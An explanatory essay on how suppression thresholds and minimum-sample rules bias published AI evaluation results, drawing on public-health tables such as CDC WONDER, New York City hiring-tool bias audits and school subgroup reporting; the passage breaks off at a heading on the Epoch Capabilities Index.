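# How Minimum-Sample and Suppression Rules Distort AI Evaluation Reports

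## Why evaluation reports hide small numbers

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves, for example by counting the programming tasks it completes or the harmful requests it agrees to help with. Developers and outside testers publish the results in tables, charts and written summaries, but they usually leave some out. They omit some figures because there were too few trials for the results to mean much, and others because publishing them would expose a person or a trade secret, or embarrass the company that made the model. Readers then judge the model by the remaining results, which can show a very different pattern from the full set.

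A table of deaths by county and age can have thousands of cells, some of which describe only one or two people. Public-health agencies therefore have written rules for when staff must replace a cell's value with a blank or a symbol, which is called suppression. Such a rule sets a display threshold, a limit that a result must pass before a report shows it. AI evaluation also has display thresholds, but its conventions are much less settled. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes consistent practices in the field as "only beginning to emerge".

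### Four kinds of report

The website Arena ranks models on a leaderboard by scores based on visitors' votes between pairs of models. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a newly released model joins the leaderboard only once its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes.

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards, usually published when the model is released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its Claude model, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, is more than 200 pages long.

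A red-team summary condenses the results of red-team testing, which *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) defines as "adversarial probing of AI systems to identify vulnerabilities". The summary is often a few paragraphs in a system card, and can be shorter. In a safety overview of its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI summarizes the human red-teaming in words, saying that Astra responds more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and refers readers to the full system card for more.

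An incident database collects reports of harm, or near-harm, from AI systems in use. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must compile something similar, a yearly report on critical safety incidents with the information anonymised and aggregated. The requirement comes from a state law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

Small numbers are common in evaluation reports, especially where a test needs scarce experts or involves dangerous subject matter. For the September 2026 system card, Anthropic had five teams of biologists design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Another test, on evading the screening of DNA orders, covered ten pathogens, and the model met every criterion for one of them. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third found it a very weak assistant and scored it 0 out of 4. Anthropic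 published all of these results and plotted each expert's rating as a separate dot, which showed a disagreement that an average would have hidden.

### The reasons for hiding a result

The most defensible reason for hiding small numbers is that they are noisy. Suppose a tester sends a model 20 harmful requests and the model complies with three. The sample size is 20, the number of events (here, failures) is three, and the rate is three divided by 20, or 15%. Epidemiologists sometimes reserve "rate" for events over a period of time, but health agencies and AI testers also use it for plain proportions.

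Evaluators usually express the uncertainty in that 15% as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would contain the true rate about 95% of the time if the whole test were repeated many times. For three failures in 20 trials, the interval runs from about 5% to 36%, so this test cannot distinguish a model that complies with one harmful request in twenty from one that complies with more than one in three. Thirty failures in 200 trials give the same 15%, but the interval narrows to between 11% and 21%.

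Small samples are even more misleading when readers compare models. If a model's true failure rate is 15%, about one in six 20-trial tests will show at most one failure, and about another one in six will show five or more. Two identical models can therefore have measured failure rates of 5% and 25%, which would make one look five times safer than the other in a table of results.

The range above comes from the Wilson score method, which suits pass/fail data. The textbook shortcut, which assumes that errors follow a bell curve, would give a range of about −1% to 31%, but a failure rate cannot be negative. In simulations, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that intervals like the shortcut's contain the true rate less often than they should when the test is small.

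Some toolmakers conclude that it is better to report nothing below a certain sample size. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a software package for analysing AI evaluations that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo says his simulations only loosely informed this cutoff. In them, false positives were hardest to control at around 15 items without losing the power to detect real differences. The more common failing is to report a figure with no indication of its uncertainty. Arawjo cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

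Noise is a weaker reason for leaving a result blank than it first appears, because the blank can hide good evidence against a claim. Three failures in 20 trials give a poor estimate of the failure rate. But if a developer had promised a rate below 1%, a result that bad would turn up by luck only about once in a thousand 20-trial tests.

Reports also hide small numbers to protect confidentiality, because an accurate result can still expose someone. The Arkansas Department of Health's *Standards for Working with Small Numbers* (2025) gives the example of a child whose neighbours know that the child is often in hospital. If a table shows one child from that community in hospital, and the reason is HIV/AIDS, the neighbours learn the diagnosis. The users of an AI model also have privacy to protect. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes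 a system that sorts samples of about 250,000 conversations into clusters by topic or behaviour, and drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the output and failed, though they did link one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimums substantially. This should help privacy, but it will also hide more of the rare uses of Claude, which are often the ones that safety researchers want to see.

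Publishers also withhold material that is commercially sensitive or that would help an attacker. The California law lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of any redactions and justify them, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. In the study of Claude conversations, Anthropic shared most of the findings about misuse but redacted descriptions of how users bypassed its safeguards. Across three groups of outside researchers, it removed or redacted 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters it reviewed.

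Publishers may also hide results because they are embarrassing. None of these documents permits this, and Anthropic's appendix explicitly rejects it, calling an unflattering finding about how people use Claude "a research result, not a privacy harm". But a publisher can omit a bad score without a written rule by not mentioning the test. An embarrassing figure may also be noisy or commercially sensitive, so outsiders often cannot tell why it was left out.

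### How health agencies write the rules

The two American state agencies below are useful because they spell out what most AI publishers leave to judgment.

In Arkansas, staff who publish tables from confidential population data must suppress every count from one to nine and any rate derived from one of those counts. They can usually publish zeros. They must also suppress other cells if a reader could use them to recover a hidden value by subtraction. Where possible, they must combine categories, such as years or age groups, so that fewer cells fall below the threshold.

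The Arkansas Department of Health took its threshold of ten from the federal National Center for Health Statistics, which had found that hiding only counts from one to four failed to prevent the disclosure of an individual's information. The department illustrates the difference with disguised birth records. One mother lives in the small part of a ZIP code that extends from County B into County A. With complete tables, a reader can subtract one total from another and learn that she is the only such mother. If the agency hides counts of one to four, the reader can determine only that there were between zero and seven births, and hiding counts of one to nine widens that range to between zero and 23.

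The standard has exceptions. Staff may publish a small count for a whole county and year if they don't break it down further. The department's science office can approve other exceptions case by case, for instance during an outbreak, when the public needs the number more than usual.

Those rules concern confidentiality and are mandatory. Arkansas's guidance on reliability is separate and only a recommendation. It mainly uses the relative standard error, the typical size of the chance error as a percentage of the estimate. For a count of rare events, this is roughly 100 divided by the square root of the count, or 25% for 16 events and 33% for nine. The department advises staff to flag rates with a relative standard error above 25% and to attach confidence intervals.

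Oregon's health analysts also separate the two concerns, but they measure them differently. Under the Office of Health Analytics' *Small Numbers Reporting Guidelines* (2024), the confidentiality test for complete records depends mainly on the denominator, the number of people in the group, and staff suppress results for groups of fewer than 50. The reliability test depends on the numerator, the number of events. Staff publish a result with 12 or more events, add a warning if there are between five and 11, and suppress it below five. They label each blank with the reason, so readers can tell whether a value was withheld "to protect confidentiality" or because the estimate was too unreliable to print.

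The two states can reach opposite decisions about the same cell. If there were seven cases of a disease among 400 people in one age group, Arkansas would normally hide the figure and Oregon would print it with a warning. If there were 15 cases among 40 people, Arkansas would publish the figure and Oregon would hide it. Both agencies mean to protect patients, but they disagree about which number to use to judge the risk. Arkansas says the risk of disclosure depends "almost entirely on the size of the numerator".

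### What triggers the rule

How a rule distorts a table depends on what triggers the rule, which can be the sample size, the number of events, or whether the publisher welcomes the result. The reason for the rule is therefore not enough to predict the distortion.

A minimum-sample rule sets a threshold on the number of trials, votes, people or benchmarks behind a result. Arena's 1,000-vote threshold and Arawjo's 15-item threshold are examples. A small-count rule sets a threshold on the number of events found, as Arkansas's rule does. Selective disclosure means deciding whether to publish a result after seeing it.

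Small-count rules and minimum-sample rules both seem to screen out thin evidence, but they can give opposite results for the same data. Arawjo's software would analyse the earlier model's three failures in 20 trials, because 20 is more than 15. Oregon's reliability test would suppress that result, because three is fewer than five. It would also suppress three failures in 2,000 trials, even though the interval around that failure rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.44%, which is strong evidence that the model rarely fails. The test measures error in proportion to the estimate, and three events are too few to meet that standard however many trials there were. That may be the right standard for an epidemiologist who wants to know whether a disease has doubled, but it withholds results that could show whether a model fails less than once in a hundred requests.

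The wording of a rule can also mislead. Anthropic's minimum cluster size is a small-count rule in its effect on the published shares, although it sounds like a minimum-sample rule. The sample is the full set of 250,000 conversations, and a cluster's size is the number of those conversations that are of one kind.

Each trigger leaves its own mark on the published results:

- A minimum-sample rule removes small groups and little-tested models whatever their scores, so the visible comparison covers a narrower set than the reader may suppose.
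- A small-count rule removes low rates more often than high ones among groups of similar size, so the visible rates run too high, as they do in CDC WONDER, the federal health-statistics system that hides counts under ten.
- Selective disclosure removes the results that the publisher dislikes, so the visible record flatters the model.

In a table of safety failures, a small-count rule tends to blank out the safest cells, whereas a publisher selectively disclosing results to protect its interests would blank out the worst. Readers can't correct for an unexplained gap unless they know which of the two caused it.

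One publisher can also apply different rules to different models. Once Arena starts testing a publicly available model, it finishes without pausing and publishes the score, whatever it is. Arena shares an unreleased model's results privately with the developer, who may withdraw the model before the votes are in. The 1,000-vote minimum applies to both, but only the developer of an unreleased model can see a score and keep it from the public.

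## Hiding small event counts makes the visible rates too high

Suppose a developer tests a model on 20 categories of harmful request, with 1,000 prompts in each, and the true failure rate is 0.8% in every category. The developer should expect about eight failures per category, but chance will produce five in some and 12 in others. The developer then publishes a table that includes only categories with at least ten failures.

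Ten failures in 1,000 prompts is 1%, so every rate in the table must be higher than the true rate of 0.8%. About 28% of the 20 categories, or five or six, will reach the threshold, and they will average 11.5 failures each. A reader who assumes they are typical will estimate the model's failure rate at 1.15%, which is 44% too high. Each printed figure correctly reports the failures observed, but the rule selects categories where chance produced more failures than expected.

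### How large the bias is

The usual model for counts like these is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of events when the events are rare and independent. Let λ be the expected number of events, X the number that actually occur, and k the lowest count that the report shows. The probability of exactly x events is

P(X = x) = e^(−λ) · λ^x / x!

To get the average of the shown counts, multiply every count from k upwards by its probability, add the results, and divide by P(X ≥ k), the chance that the report shows the count at all. The sum simplifies because x · P(X = x) equals λ · P(X = x − 1) for a Poisson count: the x cancels one factor of x!, and one λ comes out in front. Adding up P(X = x − 1) from x = k onwards gives P(X ≥ k − 1). Therefore

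average shown count = λ · P(X ≥ k − 1) / P(X ≥ k)

The probability in the numerator is always larger than the one in the denominator because it also covers the case of exactly k − 1 events, so the average shown count must exceed λ. In the red-team example, that average is 8 × 0.4075 / 0.2834, or 11.5.

Statisticians use the same model for health records. Some simulations in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals* imitate disclosure protection by drawing death counts from a Poisson distribution with a mean of ten and keeping only counts of ten or more. By the formula above, the remaining counts would average 12.3.

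The bias depends on how λ compares with the threshold. Since λ is the sample size multiplied by the event rate, the bias is largest for small groups and rare events. In the table below, the true failure rate stays at 0.8% and the threshold at ten, and only the number of prompts changes.

| Prompts per category | Expected failures | Chance that a category appears | Average failures if it appears | Visible failure rate |
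|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2 | under 0.01% | 10.2 | 4.1% |
| 500 | 4 | 0.8% | 10.5 | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 28% | 11.5 | 1.15% |
| 2,000 | 16 | 96% | 16.4 | 0.82% |

The same arithmetic applies to counties. A disease that kills eight in every 100,000 people each year will cause about 16 deaths a year in a county of 200,000 and four in a county of 50,000. The larger county will appear in nearly every annual table, with roughly the right rate. The smaller one will appear less than once a century, and when it does, its rate will be at least 20 per 100,000.

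Raising the threshold makes the bias worse. CDC's *Suppression of Rates and Counts*, which covers US cancer statistics, sets the threshold at 16 cases. At that level, about 85% of the developer's reports would show no category, and the categories that did appear would average almost 17 failures, or twice the true rate.

A small-count rule can also hide progress. Suppose the developer improves the model so that expected failures in each category fall from 12 to 4. The average among visible categories would fall only from 13.4 to 10.5, so a cut of two-thirds would look like a cut of about a fifth. The number of visible categories would be a better guide, since it would drop from about 15 to zero in most reports.

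The formula assumes that the report hides zeros along with other small counts. Arkansas usually allows staff to publish zeros, which can reverse the bias. With 500 prompts per category, about 1.8% of categories would have no failures and 0.8% would have ten or more. The visible categories would then average 3.2 failures, below the true figure of four. With 1,000 prompts, the chance of a zero is only about one in 3,000, so publishing zeros makes no practical difference.

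### Chance changes that look like progress

Suppose the developer repeats the test on the same model with fresh prompts and publishes a second report. Each category again has a 28% chance of reaching ten failures, whether or not it appeared the first time, so about 72% of the categories in the first report will be missing from the second. If the first report showed six categories, about four will disappear, and about four of the other 14 will replace them.

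A reader comparing the two reports sees four problems that appear solved and four that appear new. The developer may draw the same conclusion, especially if its staff worked on the six visible categories between the tests. But most of those categories would have dropped out of the table even if nobody had worked on them.

Some of this would happen without a threshold. Categories that did unusually badly in one test tend to do less badly in the next, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If the developer published every count, the average for the six categories would fall from 11.5 failures to about eight, and readers could see that the drop was small and that chance might explain it. A blank hides this, because a fall from 11 failures to nine looks the same as a fall from 11 to one.

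### Treating hidden counts as zero

Readers who add up the table and treat the blanks as zeros make the opposite error. The 20 categories have about 160 failures between them, but the table shows only about 65. Dividing 65 by 20,000 prompts gives a failure rate of 0.33%, less than half the true rate. Readers can therefore get an estimate of 1.15% or 0.33% from the same table, depending on how they treat the blanks.

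Readers who know the rule can put limits on the overall failure rate. Each hidden category had between one and nine failures (ignoring the rare zero), so the total must be between about 80 and 194. That puts the failure rate between 0.40% and 0.97%, a wide range that does contain the true rate.

Both errors are large in real data. *Exploring the Association Between the “Big Five” Personality Traits*, a study of fatal opioid overdoses, used death counts from CDC WONDER, which showed 2014 figures for only 585 of the study's 3,007 counties. Those 585 counties had 23,923 opioid deaths, an average of 41 each. The actual total was 28,647, so a sum over the visible counties misses about one death in six. The actual average was under ten deaths per county, less than a quarter of the visible average. The two averages probably differ mostly because the visible counties have more people, and only a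 little because of the chance variation that the formula describes.

The health-data platform MOCAN made the same mistake when it calculated state death rates by adding up county figures from WONDER. Suppression made some of the results inaccurate. MOCAN now takes the state rates from WONDER for cancer, heart disease, stroke, suicide and homicide.

Researchers have no agreed way of handling the blanks. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease* counts each hidden cell as five deaths in its totals. It then checks the trends in the most affected groups using one, five and nine, and with the hidden cells left out. Using five in the red-team example would give 137 failures, or 0.68%, which is much closer to the truth than either naive answer. Five is still an arbitrary choice, and it works less well when most hidden counts are ones and twos.

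*Trends and Disparities in Aspiration Pneumonitis Mortality With Co‐Listed Stroke* excludes suppressed cells from its trend models. This avoids treating them as zeros, but if a group averages eight or nine deaths a year, only years with above-average deaths remain in the analysis.

### The rule in CDC WONDER

WONDER, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs, lets anyone tabulate American deaths by county, age, cause and other characteristics. According to CDC's *Underlying Cause of Death*, the guide to those records, WONDER hides counts of one to nine but shows zeros. It also hides any death rate based on zero to nine deaths, which biases the visible rates upward, as described above. CDC's *Data Use Restrictions* also forbid users to publish statistics based on nine or fewer deaths.

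The rule has changed several times. Until May 2011, WONDER hid a count only if it was between one and five and covered a single county with fewer than 100,000 people over less than three years. It then began hiding zeros as well, and did not show them again until May 2023. If a county had no deaths from some cause in 2005, a user looking up that figure could have found a zero in 2010, a blank in 2015 and a zero today.

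CDC also changed its test for unreliable rates in February 2026. WONDER used to flag rates based on fewer than 20 deaths. It now withholds a rate if its 95% confidence interval is wider than 160% of the rate. By the standard Poisson calculation, the interval around ten deaths runs from 4.8 to 18.4, a width of 136% of the count, so most simple rates based on ten to 19 deaths should now pass. Someone comparing tables from before and after the change could mistake rates that are no longer flagged for a change in the number of deaths.

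According to CDC's *FAQs*, when a user sorts a table by death rate, WONDER places the suppressed rows as if their values were less than zero. A county with nine deaths among 5,000 people, a rate of 180 per 100,000, would therefore rank below a county of a million people with 100 deaths, a rate of ten per 100,000.

### What suppression does to maps of heart disease

CDC refers users who are troubled by the blanks to *The Impact of Data Suppression on Local Mortality Rates* (2014), by Chetan Tiwari, Kirsten Beyer and Gerard Rushton. They used WONDER's figures on heart disease deaths and found that suppression biases maps in a geographically predictable way. *Algorithms to Reduce Biases in Disease Rate Estimates Caused by Data Suppression*, a later paper by Irany, Al Subhi and colleagues from Tiwari's group, describes the main effect, which is that users who don't adjust for the hidden counts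 will consistently underestimate disease in rural areas.

A ten-death threshold can distort rates even for a common cause of death like heart disease, because the deaths are divided by age. Older people die of heart disease much more often, so to compare counties fairly, epidemiologists calculate a rate for each age group and then take a weighted average, with the same weights everywhere. In a constructed example, a rural county has 1, 2, 5, 8, 14 and 16 deaths in six age groups, from youngest to oldest. WONDER would show only the last two counts, or 30 of the 46 deaths. A county ten times as large with the same death rates would show all 460. If a mapmaker counts the blanks as zeros, the rural county's death rate will look about a third lower than the large county's, even though both of its visible counts are accurate.

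Tiwari, Beyer and Rushton fill in each suppressed death count by multiplying the state's death rate for the age group by the number of people of that age in the county. If 1% of people aged 65 to 74 in the state died of heart disease, the estimate for a county with 600 people of that age would be six deaths. They conclude that this largely overcomes the effects of suppression.

A later test supports that conclusion for the overall map, but much less for the hidden cells. Quick (2019), in *Estimating County-Level Mortality Rates Using Highly Censored Data From CDC WONDER*, used heart-disease deaths from 1980, which are public in full because they predate the suppression rules, so the estimates could be compared with the counts the rule would have hidden. The data cover 3,109 counties and six age groups, and nearly half of the more than 18,000 counts were below ten.

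The correction's estimates of the age-adjusted rates for all the counties had a correlation of 0.73 with the real figures, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the hidden cells alone, the correlation was between −0.01 and 0.16 in five of the six age groups. Quick gives 0.73 for the sixth, ages 45 to 54, but this may be a copying error, because each of the three methods compared has the same correlation for that age group as it does overall.

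The correlations are low partly because the method gives every hidden county in a state the same rate for a given age group, so it cannot identify counties with higher or lower death rates than their neighbours. But the real rates are also very noisy when a county has only three or four deaths, and no method could predict that noise. Quick's two alternative statistical models, which estimate the hidden counts and their uncertainty, did not exceed a correlation of 0.27 in those five age groups.

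The correction also made death rates look too high in many rural counties of the upper Midwest. Quick attributes this to the use of state averages, but the threshold may also contribute, because a county's count is more likely to fall below ten and be hidden in a year with unusually few deaths. In the red-team example, the hidden categories average 6.6 failures, so filling each blank with the overall average of eight would overstate them. The formula also has no upper limit, so it can assign 14 deaths to a cell that WONDER hid for having fewer than ten.

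Irany and colleagues tested statewide rates again on 100 synthetic heart-disease datasets. The estimates were off by about 1.3 deaths on average, compared with about 1.6 when they allocated the missing deaths by population alone. But they generated the data from the rates of groups of nearby counties, which probably favours a method that relies on regional rates.

### How far the comparison with AI tests holds

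The biggest difference between AI testing and public health statistics is that an AI tester can often run more trials. Health agencies can't add residents to a county, so to get larger counts they have to combine years or areas, which makes the figures less current or less local. A developer with an automated test can go from 1,000 prompts per category to 2,000, and then 96% of the categories appear and the bias almost vanishes. Adding trials is harder when each one needs a biologist or a chemist, as in some of Anthropic's tests.

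The red-team example also exaggerates the turnover between reports, because it gives all 20 categories the same true failure rate. If ten categories had a rate of 0.4% and the other ten 1.6%, with 1,000 prompts in each, the table would show nearly all of the categories with the higher rate and almost none of the others. The next report would show much the same categories, and they would be the ones that most need work. Which categories appear depends mostly on chance only when the expected counts are close to the threshold or below it.

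AI failures may not follow the Poisson distribution either. If the developer reuses the same prompts, many that failed before will probably fail again, and fewer categories will cross the threshold than the 72% figure implies. But failures often come in groups, for example when one way of rewording a request works on dozens of similar prompts. The counts then vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts, and the categories that cross the threshold can overstate the true rate by even more.

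Published AI evaluations rarely state a threshold on the number of failures, so it is hard to tell how often this bias affects them. The minimum cluster size in Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, for example, could produce it. A rare kind of use that tends to fall just short of the minimum will appear in some samples of 250,000 conversations but not others, and its published share will be too high whenever it appears. Anthropic could reduce the problem without weakening the minimum by drawing larger samples.

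## Minimum sample sizes change which groups and models are compared

A minimum-sample rule avoids the upward bias of a small-count rule, provided the results don't influence the number of trials. Suppose a developer tests a model in many languages and publishes a success rate only for those with at least 500 prompts. If the model's true success rate in Swahili is 70% and the developer runs 600 prompts, the measured rate might be 68% or 73%, but the developer will publish it either way. With X successes in n trials and a true rate of p, the expected value of X/n is p for any n, so hiding results with a low n does not bias the published ones.

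The proviso fails, for example, if the developer runs 300 prompts in each language and adds another 300 only where the first batch went well. Some languages will then reach the threshold because their first batch scored well by chance, so the published rates will be slightly too high.

Even when that condition holds, the languages that meet the minimum may differ from those that don't. Developers tend to have fewer prompts in languages with less text online, and models often perform worse in those languages. The average can therefore cover an easier set of languages than the reader assumes, even if every figure in the table is sound.

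### An average can fall while every group improves

In the example below, five widely used languages meet the threshold in year one. By year two, the developer has collected enough prompts to also report five less widely used ones, and the model's score has risen by two percentage points in each of the ten.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Five larger languages | 90% | 92% |
| Five smaller languages | 70% (hidden) | 72% |
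| Average of the languages shown | 90% | 82% |
| Average of all ten languages | 80% | 82% |

The displayed average falls by eight points although the model improved in every language. This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in what is included in it. When groups join a table and none leave, the change in a simple average has two parts:

change = gain of the groups shown both times + newcomers' share × (newcomers' rate − other groups' rate)

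Here that is 2 + 0.5 × (72 − 92), or −8. Weighting by prompts reduces the effect, but with 1,000 prompts in each larger language and 500 in each smaller one, the year-two average would still be 85.3%, well below 90%.

Conversely, if the developer raised the threshold to 1,000 prompts, the smaller languages would drop out of the average, which would rise from 82% to 92% with no change in the model. A developer can guard against both errors by also publishing the change for the languages that appear in both years, which here is a gain of two points.

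### New York's audits of hiring tools

If a report compares groups with each other, dropping a small group can also change the figures for those that remain. New York City's Local Law 144 requires reports of this kind for software that scores, ranks or classifies job candidates and carries substantial weight in the decision. Employers may use the software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and they have posted a summary of the results.

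Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor calculates a selection rate, the share of applicants whom the tool moves forward, for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by that of the most selected group to get its impact ratio. The law sets no pass mark, but readers often apply the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

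When calculating impact ratios, an auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The department added this exception to the final version after public comments on its second draft. The published summary must still give the auditor's justification, the number of applicants in the group and its selection rate.

In the following example, group C makes up 1.6% of the applicants, so the auditor may exclude it.

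| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio with C | Impact ratio without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| B | 500 | 160 | 32% | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| C | 25 | 15 | 60% | 1.00 | – |

When the table includes C, the two larger groups, A and B, fall well short of four-fifths of C's rate. Removing C makes A the standard of comparison, and B then just meets the four-fifths mark, even though the tool and its decisions haven't changed.

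There is a good statistical case for leaving C out. Its 60% rests on 15 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 77%, so C's true rate could be almost as low as A's. Using the highest rate as the basis for comparison adds to the problem, because the highest of several noisy rates is usually an overestimate. If a tool selected 40% of every group on average, the highest rate among five groups of 25 people would average about 51%. Even with no real difference between the groups, Group A's ratio would fall below 0.8 more than half the time.

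A percentage cutoff is a poor way to identify noisy groups, though. In one of the department's sample audits, with only 168 applicants, an auditor must include a group of four people because it makes up 2.4% of the data. Three of the four score above the median, a rate of 75% with an interval from 30% to 95%. In a pool of a million applicants, an auditor could exclude a group of 15,000 people even though its selection rate would be accurate to within a percentage point.

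Another sample audit in the notice covers 2,571 applicants. Its only impact ratio below 0.8 is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selected seven out of 17. They make up 0.7% of the data, so an auditor could lawfully exclude the one ratio that might prompt a question. But if the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90.

The disclosure duties make the exclusion much less harmful than an ordinary blank. Anyone who has C's selection rate can divide 40% by 60% to recover the ratio of 0.67. Readers can also see from the number of applicants how little evidence supports that ratio.

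Auditors don't all apply the method the same way. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. By definition, no impact ratio can exceed one, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. Most of these came from a single auditor, whose way of aggregating data sometimes made the standard a group other than the most selected one. In one other audit, the auditor apparently chose the standard only from groups above 2% but still reported ratios for smaller ones. In the example above, that approach would give ratios of 1.00 for A, 0.80 for B and 1.50 for C.

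The exclusion mostly affected the same groups. Gerchick and colleagues found that it frequently removed the ratios for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants and for American Indian or Alaska Native applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in 13 earlier audit reports containing 386 impact ratios. About 20% of the ratios had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups, while 96% exceeded 0.8. A reader who saw only the 96% figure could easily conclude that the tools treated everyone fairly, even though the audits contained little information about some groups.

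Missing demographic data is a bigger problem than the 2% rule. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. To see how much this could matter, they assigned all x unknown applicants to one group at a time:

selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

The department's sample audit of 2,571 people leaves out another 250 whose race or sex is unknown. By this formula, the selection rate could be anywhere from 32% to 70% for white men, and from 3% to 96% for the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. Across the real audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in this worst case, which the researchers consider unlikely. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones.

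Employers can get larger samples by pooling their data, which the law allows, but the pooled selection rates then depend partly on which employers each group applied to. Suppose one employer's tool selects 60% of both men and women, and another's selects 20% of both. If 800 men and 200 women apply to the first employer, and 200 men and 800 women apply to the second, the pooled rates are 52% for men and 28% for women. The women's impact ratio is 0.54 in the pooled data, even though it is 1 at each employer. Pooling can hide a real disparity in the same way. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data in an employer's audit came from that employer.

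The 2% exception is easy to reverse in principle, but only if the employer has posted an audit that the public can find. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review that called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential ones, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's summary, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or didn't post an audit.

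### Subgroups in American schools

American schools have used minimum sample sizes for much longer. The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in 2002, required public schools to test pupils and report the scores separately for subgroups defined by race, poverty, disability and other categories. If any subgroup missed its target, the whole school failed. Each state set a minimum subgroup size, and schools did not have to meet separate targets for smaller subgroups.

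The minimums varied widely by state. According to Education Week (2006), Maryland schools could disregard subgroups of five pupils or fewer, while West Virginia schools could disregard those of 50 or fewer. A school with 40 Black pupils was accountable for their results as a group in Maryland but not in West Virginia.

In April 2006 the Associated Press estimated that, because of minimum subgroup sizes, schools were not counting about 1.9 million pupils' scores in the racial subgroups (Education Week, *NCLB's Counting Problems*, 2006). About 445,000 of these pupils were Black, or one in ten Black pupils nationwide, according to a passage quoted in Miller's *Gaming the scores* (2006). The 1.9 million were around 7% of the more than 25 million pupils the law required schools to test.

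The news agency estimated these figures from enrolment data and the states' plans. The pupils still counted in their schools' overall results, as the agency's own article in the Bangor Daily News explained, although some later articles claimed that schools weren't counting them at all. FairTest, which campaigns against the misuse of tests, was right about this exaggeration, but its *Are Students Not Counted?* also dismissed the affair as "a fake controversy". The law required separate scores because a good overall average can hide a group that is doing badly, and these pupils' groups didn't get that check.

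States set minimums partly to protect students' privacy. The Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *Isle schools cull test data to avoid distortions* (2006) gives the example of a Hawaiian elementary school that tested only one Hispanic pupil in 2003–04. If the school had reported that its Hispanic subgroup failed, it would have identified that child.

The other reason for a minimum was reliability, which mattered more because one failing subgroup could fail the whole school. If each subgroup has a 10% chance of missing its target by chance, a school with one counted subgroup will fail unfairly 10% of the time, and a school with five about 41% of the time, assuming the subgroups' results are independent. A low minimum can therefore penalise diverse schools for having more groups to count.

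California tried to balance these concerns with a mixed rule (Education Week, 2005). A subgroup counted if it had at least 50 pupils and made up 15% of those with valid scores, or if it had at least 100 pupils whatever its share. The 100-pupil threshold prevents a large school from ignoring a large group just because it is a small percentage of the total. New York's hiring rule has no such provision, so an auditor can exclude 15,000 people.

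Congress replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015 with the Every Student Succeeds Act but still let states set the minimum subgroup size. Each state must now use the same minimum for every subgroup, explain why it is statistically sound, and ensure that it protects pupils' identities, according to extracts from the law published by the Bureau of Indian Education.

The federal Institute of Education Sciences issued guidance on choosing a minimum sample size in 2017. According to CADRE, a research centre at the University of Colorado, the institute concluded that the choice involves difficult tradeoffs, and it recommended no figure because the law barred it from recommending one. Most state systems now use a minimum between five and 30, according to the Center for Assessment's *Guidance for Addressing N-Size in School Accountability and Reporting Systems*.

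Much of the disagreement comes from using one minimum for both privacy and reliability. An earlier federal report had supported a minimum of ten to protect privacy in published data. Education Next's *How State ESSA Accountability Plans Can Shine a Statistically Sound Light* points out that penalizing schools requires more reliable results than that minimum provides, so the debate over numbers from ten to 30 is about reliability. Georgia uses separate minimums, publishing results for groups of ten or more on the state report card but requiring 15 for accountability, according to All4Ed's *N Size in ESSA State Plans* (2018).

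Lower minimums allow reports to include results for more pupils. PACE's *Making Students Visible* compared several thresholds in a group of California districts and found that a minimum of 20 had clear advantages, especially for historically underserved pupils. In 2024 a Colorado task force also recommended lowering thresholds and looking for ways to limit the volatility that small schools would then face.

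Changing the minimum makes results harder to compare across years, because it changes which subgroups are included. All4Ed reports that Ohio planned to lower its minimum from 25 pupils to 20 and then to 15 over three school years. A subgroup of 18 pupils would have entered the accountability system in the third year even if nothing at the school had changed. Anyone counting Ohio's failing subgroups over that period would need to separate those that were newly included from those that had got worse.

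### The Epoch Capabilities Index

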